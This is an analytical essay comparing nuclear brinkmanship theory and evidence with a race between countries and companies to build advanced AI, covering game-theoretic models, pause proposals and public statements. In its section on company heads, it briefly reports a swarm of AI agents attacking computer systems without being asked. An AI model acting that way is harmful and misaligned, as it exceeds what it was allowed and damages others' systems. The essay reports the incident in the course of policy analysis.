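In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the American economist Thomas Schelling proposed a way to make threats of nuclear war more believable. A leader who would never start such a war on purpose can still make an unintended one more likely, for example by putting forces on alert or fighting a small war. Schelling (1980) called this a threat that leaves something to chance. The other side has reason to believe it because nobody fully controls what happens next, and war could come from a false alarm or from "somebody's panic, madness, or mischief".

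Schelling compared risking nuclear war to rocking a boat. If one passenger threatens to drown both of them unless the other rows, the other won't believe it, but rocking the boat so that it might tip over is more persuasive. In the purest version of this tactic, a leader sets up a roulette wheel that spins once a day, with a known chance each time of starting total war. The wheel keeps spinning until the other side complies, and even the leader who set it up can't stop it.

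Schelling also calculated how large the risk must be. In his formula, a threat works only if the chance of war is above 1/(1 + X), where X is the target's loss from war divided by its gain from going ahead, both measured relative to backing down. This threshold equals the target's e on the scale used here.

Suppose the target's e is 0.05 and the threatener's is 0.10, so that the threatener values conceding at 0.9, and there is a one-in-five chance that the target misunderstands the threat or can't stop in time. Threatening certain war is then worth only 0.8 to the threatener, which is worse than conceding, while threatening a 6% chance of war is worth about 0.97. The smaller threat reduces the overall chance of war from 20% to 1.2%. But a leader who would have conceded rather than threaten certain war now has a reason to risk war.

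Making an opponent undo something is usually harder than stopping them from doing it. Schelling observed that a leader who wants the opponent to retreat often has to start the danger first and keep it going until the opponent complies. The blockade of Cuba worked this way, since the missiles were already on the island. Even a small risk adds up over time. At 1% a week, the chance of disaster over ten weeks is almost 10%. As Schelling pointed out, leaders who get through such a crisis learn little about how dangerous it was, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe.

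### Raising the risk in turns

The political scientist Robert Powell turned Schelling's idea into mathematical models, in which each state can concede or raise the risk and doesn't know how much risk its rival will accept. The table shows a simplified contest between state A, with an e of 0.10, and state B, with an e of 0.05. They take turns, and each step is one percentage point more dangerous than the last. The final column shows how confident a state must be that its rival will concede next for the step to be worth taking. It assumes that the state plans to concede if the rival raises the risk again.

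| Step | State | Chance of war in this step | Total chance of war so far | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1% | 1.0% | 23% |
| 2 | B | 2% | 3.0% | 61% |
| 3 | A | 3% | 5.9% | 47% |
| 4 | B | 4% | 9.7% | 89% |
| 5 | A | 5% | 14.2% | 66% |
| 6 | B | B concedes, because the next step carries a 6% chance | 14.2% | None is high enough |

By the time B gives way, the two states have run a 14% risk of war. Neither would have accepted that risk at the start, even for certain victory. Each step made sense at the time because the earlier risks had passed and the rival might have been about to give in.

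If both states had known each other's thresholds, B would have conceded at once, without any danger. In Powell's models, uncertainty about the rival keeps a crisis going. It also means that the state with more at stake can lose. A continues at step 3 only if it thinks there is at least a 47% chance that B will concede. If A puts the chance at 40%, it gives up, even though it could have outlasted B. So we can't infer from the outcome of a crisis which leader had the higher e.

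A numerical model of brinkmanship in the Cuban missile crisis suggests that the two sides came very close to the brink (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath 2023). The estimate depends on assumptions about how much Kennedy and Khrushchev valued each outcome, which we know only within rough limits.

In early brinkmanship models, military strength hardly mattered. Powell changed this in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015). In his model, a state that uses more force is more likely to win but also raises the risk of nuclear war. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025) assumes instead that the risk depends on how long the fighting lasts. Evenly matched armies fight for longer, which leaves more time for a fatal mistake. By Schram's formula, a war with a 9% chance of turning nuclear when the sides are evenly matched would have only about a 3.5% chance if one side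 were 90% likely to win the conventional war.

A leader who fears nuclear war may attack harder to end the fighting quickly. Schram suggests that this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 so forcefully, although Soviet leaders had other reasons to want a quick end to it. If Schram is right, an aggressive move can be evidence that a leader fears catastrophe.

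### Dangers outside the leader's control

The decision rule uses the leader's own estimate of the danger, which may be too low. Suppose a leader with an e of 0.05 sees a 4% chance of war and stands firm. If dangers the leader doesn't know about add a separate 10% chance, the real risk is almost 14%. Kennedy was in this position in 1962, when he didn't know about the short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba or the nuclear torpedo on the submarine B-59.

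Some of the hidden danger came from the American side. During the crisis an American U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and the US fighters sent up in response carried nuclear-tipped missiles because this was standard during an alert. Pauly and McDermott give this example in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), where they argue that people at the top of an organisation tend to overestimate their control over events and so make too little allowance for accidents.

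Leaders also tend to see an enemy government as more united than their own, so they may treat one officer's mistake as a decision by the enemy's leader. Allies can make similar errors about each other. Khrushchev blamed Castro for shooting down a U-2 over Cuba, when a Soviet officer had done it.

Pauly and McDermott disagree with Schelling about how chance leads to war. Schelling thought the threat worked because leaders did not fully control the final decision. Pauly and McDermott reply that, unless a subordinate can fire without permission, an accident starts a nuclear war only if someone decides to respond with nuclear weapons. In their view, a crisis is frightening because nobody can be sure how a leader will react to fear, anger or humiliation. A normally cautious leader might do something that no weighing of the consequences would justify.

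If they are right, we can learn little about e from a decision made in panic or anger. But their examples illustrate the theory without testing it, and emotion can explain restraint as easily as escalation. Kennedy may have put off a reprisal for the U-2 lost over Cuba because his anger passed, or because he thought of better reasons to hold back. McDermott (2026) argues that new weapons, including those that use AI, make such misjudgements more likely by putting leaders under more time pressure.

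### The leader's own political survival

A defeat that hardly hurts a country can end its leader's career. Suppose losing a base harms the country by 0.02 on the scale used here. The leader thinks it would also bring a 50% chance of losing office, and values staying in office at 0.2. The leader's e is then 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.12, six times its value if only the country's loss counted.

Robert Kennedy wrote in his memoir that, during the missile crisis, he told his brother that Congress would have impeached him if he had not acted, and that the president agreed. The memoir is unreliable on other points, and Robert may have meant the remark as comfort, because he made it after the president had announced the blockade. But the exchange fits President Kennedy's earlier doubt that his presidency could survive another failure like the Bay of Pigs.

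Fear of losing power may also keep a leader fighting after the war is lost. In *War and Punishment* (2000), the political scientist Hein Goemans argued that this danger is greatest in partly repressive regimes, whose leaders can expect exile, prison or death after even a moderate defeat. A worse defeat would add little to their punishment, so they have a reason to gamble on a small chance of victory. Goemans based this mainly on the First World War, when no one had nuclear weapons. In a war with nuclear weapons, the gamble could also kill the leader, which makes it less attractive to leaders who would otherwise survive defeat in exile or prison.

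Some leaders have conceded despite the danger to themselves, as Khrushchev did over Cuba and Nawaz Sharif did over Kargil. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, and Cuba was one of their complaints. Both men knew when they gave way that other powerful people might blame them, though neither could be sure that he would lose power.

### Do people gamble to avoid a loss?

According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point and often take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. In one of their experiments, 95 people chose between losing 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The average loss from the gamble was larger, but 92% chose it. When the same sums were gains, 80% took the certain 3,000.

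The same defeat could therefore have a different e depending on how the leader thinks about it. Kennedy saw the missiles in Cuba as damage to an existing position, while Khrushchev was giving up a base he had only just acquired. Prospect theory predicts that Kennedy would take more risk to get his way, which fits what happened. Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941 may be another example. Pauly and McDermott report that Japanese leaders knew the attack was a tremendous risk but thought it gave them their best chance of survival. The army minister, Hideki Tojo, said that sometimes a man "has to jump, with his eyes closed" from a high temple veranda.

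The problem with such explanations is that a historian can choose the starting point after learning what the leader did. Khrushchev could have come to see the base as his own by late October, in which case giving it up would have been a loss for him too.

Prospect theory can also predict caution. People tend to give too much weight to very small chances, which is one reason they buy insurance. In another of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, 83% of people preferred a certain loss of 5 pounds to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. The theory suggests that a leader choosing between a modest defeat and a remote chance of nuclear war might accept the defeat for the same reason. Leaders should be more tempted to gamble when every option looks bad and disaster already seems fairly likely.

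### What decides nuclear crises?

Researchers have tried to test these ideas by comparing the outcomes of many crises. Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) covers 20 crises between nuclear powers from 1945 to 2001. He paired up the states involved and counted each pair once from each side, which gave 52 observations. States with more nuclear weapons than their opponent got what they wanted a little over half the time, compared with about one time in six for states with fewer. The link remained after he allowed for factors such as conventional strength and how close the crisis was to each state's territory.

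Kroenig argues that the state with the larger arsenal would suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore tolerate more risk. If a leader considers defeat a tenth as bad as full destruction, e is 0.1. If a larger arsenal could halve the damage from a nuclear war, e would double to 0.2, even though the leader would dislike defeat no more than before.

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, appeared in the same journal issue and reached a very different conclusion. It analysed just over 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state threatened another with military force unless it changed its behaviour. Nuclear powers succeeded about 20% of the time and other states about 32%. After adjusting for differences between the cases, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no sign that having nuclear weapons made these threats more effective. They explain why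 in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their later book. Coercion works best when a state can take what it wants or can hurt its opponent without unacceptable consequences for itself, and nuclear weapons are of little use for conquest.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Kroenig asked which of two nuclear powers prevails in a crisis, while Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether nuclear powers are better than other states at getting what they demand, including from countries without nuclear weapons. A larger arsenal could matter in a crisis between two nuclear powers even if nuclear weapons do little, on average, to help states get what they demand.

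Both studies have serious weaknesses. Kroenig's 52 observations are not independent, because one side's victory usually means the other side's failure, and several pairs come from the same crisis. Sechser and Fuhrmann's cases may leave out the most effective threats, since a state that expects a nuclear power to get its way may give in before receiving a demand. Researchers also have to judge who won each crisis. A researcher who knew only what was public in 1962 would record the Cuban crisis as a clear American victory, but the secret removal of American missiles from Turkey makes it look more like a bargain.

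Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, note that it is hard to decide which cases to study and what to compare them with. They also argue that crises differ in how far leaders can control escalation and how much they would gain by using nuclear weapons first, so one theory may not fit them all. *Threading the Needle* (2025) puts more weight on conventional forces. It argues that a state can coerce a nuclear rival by threatening a limited operation, if the operation would succeed without escalating further than the state is willing to risk.

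Neither set of statistics includes leaders' estimates of the chance of war, so we can't calculate e from them. If Kroenig is right, though, leaders see some nuclear wars as worse than others, and giving every catastrophe a value of 0 hides a difference that affects their choices.

### War games and public surveys

War games show how officials behave when they have to choose. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly examined the declassified records of 26 games in which American officials and officers acted out Cold War crises. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none. They worried about escalation, America's reputation, and what allies and the public would think.

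The players' reluctance against opponents without nuclear weapons suggests that fear of retaliation was not their only reason for holding back. But losing a game has no real-world consequences, so they felt less pressure to avoid defeat than a president would. They also knew that colleagues were watching, and few of them would have made the final decision in a real crisis.

Members of the public seem much more willing to use nuclear weapons. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino described a survey in which Americans read about an imaginary war. Iran had killed about 2,400 American military personnel in an attack on an aircraft carrier. The United States could invade and lose about 20,000 soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender with a nuclear strike on a city, killing 100,000 civilians. About 56% preferred the strike, and 48% still did when expected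 civilian deaths rose to two million.

*Atomic Aversion* (2013), an earlier survey by Daryl Press, Sagan and Valentino, found that support for a nuclear strike depended heavily on how likely it was to work. It asked respondents whether to destroy a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory with conventional or nuclear weapons. About 19% preferred the nuclear strike when both options were equally likely to work, rising to about half when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work. This supports the suspicion that leaders have sometimes refused to use nuclear weapons because they doubted the weapons would help.

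None of these respondents had to risk shared catastrophe, because neither Iran nor the terrorist group could destroy the United States in return. Their answers are evidence of how they weighed the lives of American soldiers against those of foreign civilians, and of how little a nuclear taboo restrained some of them. The answers don't show how much risk of their own destruction the respondents would accept to avoid defeat.

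Surveys of the public are also a weak guide to how leaders would act. A respondent answers in a few minutes, without advisers who disagree or allies who threaten to close their bases, and never has to give the order. Truman did not use the bomb in Korea even when most voters favoured it. Public opinion could still influence a leader who fears losing office, particularly if voters would punish a costly invasion more than a nuclear strike.

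### An AI race for a £2 prize

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment that tested behaviour in something closer to an AI race. Participants recruited online played in pairs as rival companies, and the main analysis covers 338 of them. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Safe player earned 0.6 and the Unsafe player 2.4.

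The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

From the second round onwards, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. In the 90% group, two players who always chose Unsafe for nine rounds could each expect about 7 units, while two who always chose Safe would each get 59. The data did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's prediction that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, or their prediction that a person's general attitude to risk would predict their choices.

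The finding in the paper's title came from later, exploratory analysis, and the evidence for it is weak. If both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would turn a 50% chance into about 57%. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The estimates suggest that players who had chosen Unsafe were instead more likely to choose it again when they were further ahead.

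The rival's last move was a better predictor. When both players had previously chosen Safe and were about level, a rival's switch to Unsafe raised the other player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 80%. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would now choose it about 65% of the time. Even this effect may not be purely causal, because each player's choices depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race.

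Experiments with small stakes can show whether people copy a rival's risky behaviour when the rules reward speed. The players in this one did, without any ideology, hatred or fear for their lives. But the experiment can't show how people rank defeat against catastrophe, because the payoffs fixed that ranking in advance. Over nine rounds, a player who always chose Safe against a rival who always chose Unsafe would earn 5.4 units, while the rival would earn 121.6 without a setback and nothing with one. For someone who cared only about the money, losing was therefore almost as bad as a setback from the start (e would be about 0.96). A setback also hurt only the winner, so the players faced no shared catastrophe.

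*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026), a companion study, had seven language models play the same race and found no common strategy, but it doesn't measure how human leaders behave.

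## Does the nuclear record carry over to a race to build advanced AI?

The nuclear record carries over only partly. Leaders in nuclear crises gave up bases, allies and whole wars to avoid catastrophe, and conceding usually made them safer. A government that stops building advanced AI may gain much less safety, because its rival could still build a system that ruins both countries. A leader who fears catastrophe far more than defeat might therefore keep racing, but would have good reason to stop if both sides stopped together and each could verify that the other had.

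### When stopping alone doesn't help

When Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles from Cuba, the risk of war fell sharply. But restraint did not always seem safe in nuclear crises. Kennedy expected trouble over Berlin even if he left the missiles alone. A leader who fears a surprise attack, as some Soviet officers may have in 1983, doesn't think holding back is safe either. In an AI race, leaders would normally see danger in holding back.

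By the decision rule, a leader does better by racing if e is greater than (p − r) / (1 − q − r), where p is now the chance of catastrophe if the country races, r is the chance of catastrophe if it stops, and q is the chance that it races and loses anyway. If r equals p, the threshold is zero. Racing is then better for any e above zero, as long as it offers some chance of victory, because stopping gives up that chance without reducing the danger.

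The table uses invented figures, in which racing brings a 20% chance of catastrophe, a 40% chance of defeat and a 40% chance of victory.

| Chance of catastrophe if the country stops alone | e must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.20 |
| 15% | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0 |
| 25% | No minimum; racing is better even for a leader who doesn't mind losing |

The top row resembles a nuclear crisis in which conceding is safe. A leader with an e of 0.05 would stop in the first three rows and race in the last two. So even if we knew from nuclear crises that leaders have a low e, we couldn't conclude that they would stop building AI.

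Much depends on how much one country's restraint reduces the danger. Its rival might take more care without a competitor, but might also be the more careless of the two. Roussel and colleagues assume a small reduction. In the version of their model where small leads matter most, a state that pauses against an equal rival still has an 18% chance of winning, and the overall risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 12%.

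### Tan's cancellation result

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, David Tan builds a model of a race in which r equals p. Two countries are able to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every human mental task. Deploying it costs I. With probability π it is safe and worth V, of which the second country gets a share S. Otherwise both countries suffer a loss of D. Their expected payoffs are:

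- First country: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Second country: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a country is first or second, so it cancels out when the country compares the two. If S is below one half, being first is better whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of being safe. The first country to deploy it loses 1 by deploying and gains 3 if it is safe, while the second country gains nothing. If each country would lose 10 in a catastrophe, the first can expect to lose 0.6 overall and the second 2. If each would lose 100, they can expect to lose 18.6 and 20. Either way, being first is better by 1.4.

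Tan calls the range of values in which a country would deploy AGI despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". In this example, it runs from a V of 1.25 to 3.75 when the harm from catastrophe (D) is 10, and up to 26.25 when D is 100. On the scale used here, ignoring the cost of deployment, e is V / (V + D). A V of 3 gives an e of about 0.23 in the first case and 0.03 in the second, so countries in Tan's model can race even if they don't strongly dislike defeat.

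Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds back survives. With the same numbers, a first strike would be worthwhile only if the value of success were above 3.75 when the loss from war is 10, or above 26.25 when the loss is 100. A more destructive war therefore makes a first strike less attractive, whereas a more destructive AI catastrophe has no effect on the race. This contrast is a little too neat, because the fears of surprise attack in 1983 suggest that holding back did not always seem safe.

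The cancellation result depends on strong assumptions. The first is that the race is already under way, so each country takes for granted that the other will deploy if it doesn't. The second is that the losing country gets almost nothing, because the winner's AGI gives it complete military and economic dominance. The third is that both countries would suffer equally from a catastrophe and are equally likely to cause one.

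If the second country received half the prize, neither would have a reason to go first. In the example where catastrophe means a loss of 10, a 40% share would be enough to delay deployment until the two countries together could expect to gain from it. But the loser would have to trust the winner to keep its promise to share, and the winner would be powerful enough to break it.

If the countries are not equally careful, fear of catastrophe can make the race worse. Suppose a country thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 10, deploying first reduces the country's expected loss by 1, which covers the whole cost of deployment. It would deploy even an AGI with no other benefit, just to keep its rival from going first. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the potential loss,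 so the people most afraid of a catastrophe may be the most eager to win.

### Stopping together

Tan's calculation compares being first with being second, but a third possibility is that neither country deploys. If that outcome is worth 0 to both, a country in the example above would rather hold back than deploy and expect to lose 0.6, provided it trusts its rival to hold back too. The same is true throughout the suicide region, where deploying brings an expected loss by definition. The region is larger when a catastrophe would do more harm, so a joint halt could then last in a wider range of cases.

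This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described. It fits the finding of both Roussel and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues that a large enough danger can make mutual restraint stable. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, when rivals can still decide whether to cooperate. The models therefore differ mainly on whether rivals already racing can come to trust each other.

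The comparison also leaves out what the countries could learn by waiting. Tan assumes that safety improves with research time. By his formula, if one year of research gives a 39% chance of a safe AGI, two years give 63%. In that case, a joint delay of a year would raise the chance by 24 percentage points, but a country overlooks that benefit if it only asks whether to be first or second today.

A leader who fears defeat more has less reason to stop alone but more reason to join a mutual halt. The earlier race had a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 40% chance of defeat. Assume that a safe mutual halt is worth 0.8 and that the rival's AI is just as dangerous. If defeat is half as bad as catastrophe (e = 0.5), racing is worth 0.6 and stopping alone is worth 0.4. If defeat is a tenth as bad (e = 0.1), racing is worth 0.76 and stopping alone is worth 0.72. The halt is the best outcome in both cases,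 but its advantage over racing is 0.2 in the first case and 0.04 in the second.

That leader would also worry more about cheating. Aarne and Petrie find that a high enough risk of catastrophe can make an agreement stable, no matter how likely a cheat would be to win. They value victory at 1.5 and keeping the agreement at 1, which means the risk must be above one in three. A country already ahead is harder to bring into an agreement. By their formula, a country with an 80% chance of winning would join only if the risk of catastrophe were above about 17%, although the country behind could offer it concessions.

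Monitoring helps only up to a point. Aarne and Petrie warn that if an agreement only verifies how countries use their AI chips, those countries keep large amounts of unrestricted computing power and could resume the race very quickly if the agreement collapsed. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while the rival is far from success, but near the end, a country that learns it is about to lose might rush out an unsafe system.

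### What else is different?

Leaders disagree far more about the danger of AI than they did about the effects of nuclear war. Kennedy's officials could give him casualty estimates, but AI researchers can't offer anything comparable. Aarne and Petrie cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers in which the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Roussel and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more.

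Two leaders with the same e could therefore make opposite choices. If stopping were safe and racing guaranteed victory unless it caused a catastrophe, a leader with an e of 0.05 would race if they put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and stop if they put it at 10%. Kennedy and LeMay also disagreed mainly about probabilities, but they at least agreed on what a nuclear weapon could do.

The potential gain is larger too. Kennedy's main aim in 1962 was to remove a base that hadn't been there a few months earlier. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He thinks delay also leads to deaths, which leaders hardly had to consider in a nuclear crisis.

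A bigger prize can raise e without making defeat worse. If catastrophe is worth 0, defeat 50 and victory 60, e is about 0.17. If victory is worth 100 instead, e is 0.5. This applies only to gains the winner keeps, because if cures and cheap goods spread to the losing country, defeat becomes less bad as well.

An AI race also has no obvious final moment when a leader must choose. Developers decide when to train a model, how long to test it, and whether to use it to build the next one. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes "pacing" as choosing how fast development goes, rather than halting it and resuming later. Pacing gives leaders ways to reduce the danger without accepting defeat. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. But shortcuts can be harder to resist in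 a series of small decisions than in a single large one, because no one shortcut seems likely to cause the disaster.

Companies make many of these decisions, and for them defeat may mean losing customers and investors to a firm in the same city, which is far less serious than foreign conquest. Yet a company that stops alone may reduce the danger even less than a country would, because it has more rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's essay, quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that is missing.

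Amodei acknowledges that commercial competition can make the risks worse. The political communication scholar David Karpf agrees, but doubts that the industry can restrain itself. Karpf (2026) points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's worries did not lead him to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

The American government has left much of the responsibility for AI safety with the companies. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Even if we knew Trump's e, it would explain only some of the choices that determine the danger, because the companies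 make others.

### What governments have said

A leader may favour racing because catastrophe seems unlikely, or because it seems likely but wouldn't be prevented if only their side stopped. Neither reason requires a high e, and public statements often fit both.

JD Vance, the American vice president, came close to stating the second position in May 2025. Interviewed in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025), he was unsure whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, because China might not pause too. His doubt was about r, and he didn't dismiss the danger or say that losing to China would be worse than losing control of AI. In another interview, which Blaze Media headlined "Full pedal to the metal", he stressed that American dominance in AI was critical for military defence.

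According to Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026), the Trump administration pushed back when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. But it also agreed to a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in his November essay. The administration would have little use for such a hotline if it saw no danger in AI. It may have opposed a slowdown because it thinks the danger is modest or that slowing down would help China.

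Chinese officials have publicly supported both safety and development. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI safety to the brakes a driver needs before pressing the accelerator. That July, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. Neither statement shows what China would do if it had to choose between falling behind and risking a loss of control. China also has a competitive reason to cooperate, because its companies are behind and a joint slowdown would limit how far the Americans could pull ahead.

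American leaders may also be wrong about what China wants. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Douthat in May 2026 that it was hard to call this a race because the two countries had very different goals for AI. If China is less intent on building superintelligence than American leaders assume, r would be smaller after an American pause, and pausing alone would be safer than they think.

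In September 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. The bill suggests that they take the danger seriously, but not necessarily that they would accept defeat by China. They might expect other countries to follow, or think that an American halt would greatly reduce the danger on its own.

### What company heads have said

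The heads of several leading AI companies accept that the danger is serious and build the technology anyway. In 2023 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. According to Goertzel, Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, and Hassabis did so more cautiously. Goertzel, a long-standing AGI researcher, considers the argument that superintelligence would kill everyone "extremely incorrect". Someone with that view could favour racing regardless of how bad they thought defeat would be.

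Amodei said he changed his mind about the pace of development because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. He thought a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could have caused catastrophic damage. Tan predicts that limited disasters of this kind, or "warning shots", won't slow a race unless they change what the winner and loser receive. The attack led some company heads to call for a slowdown, which is a small piece of evidence against his prediction, but they did not stop development.

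In November, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits were great, and that building AI safely was possible. He added, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." Taken at face value, this suggests that he would accept defeat if building AI safely proved impossible. But he didn't say how high the risk would have to be, and the promise is easy to make while he believes that the right choices can make the risk "very small".

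Tan uses Amodei as an example of someone who races because he trusts himself more than his rivals. Amodei denies this. He says his "Race to the Top" means setting an example that other companies will feel pressure to follow, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. If it works, Anthropic's restraint would reduce the danger from its rivals as well as from itself, making r lower than Tan's model assumes.

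Anthropic has now tested that idea, at some disadvantage to itself. It delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage of his essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

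Amodei put the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so a six-week delay could make Anthropic lose its place among American companies without letting China overtake the United States. The delay is therefore some evidence that Amodei has a fairly low e for commercial defeat, but almost no evidence about his e for defeat by China. The delay may not have reduced the danger much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

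Lifland and his colleagues are more worried than Amodei. They think making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate one. But if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China" while trying to slow China down. Their unwillingness to stop alone indefinitely doesn't mean they think defeat is nearly as bad as catastrophe, because they expect a Chinese race to superintelligence to be dangerous for everyone.
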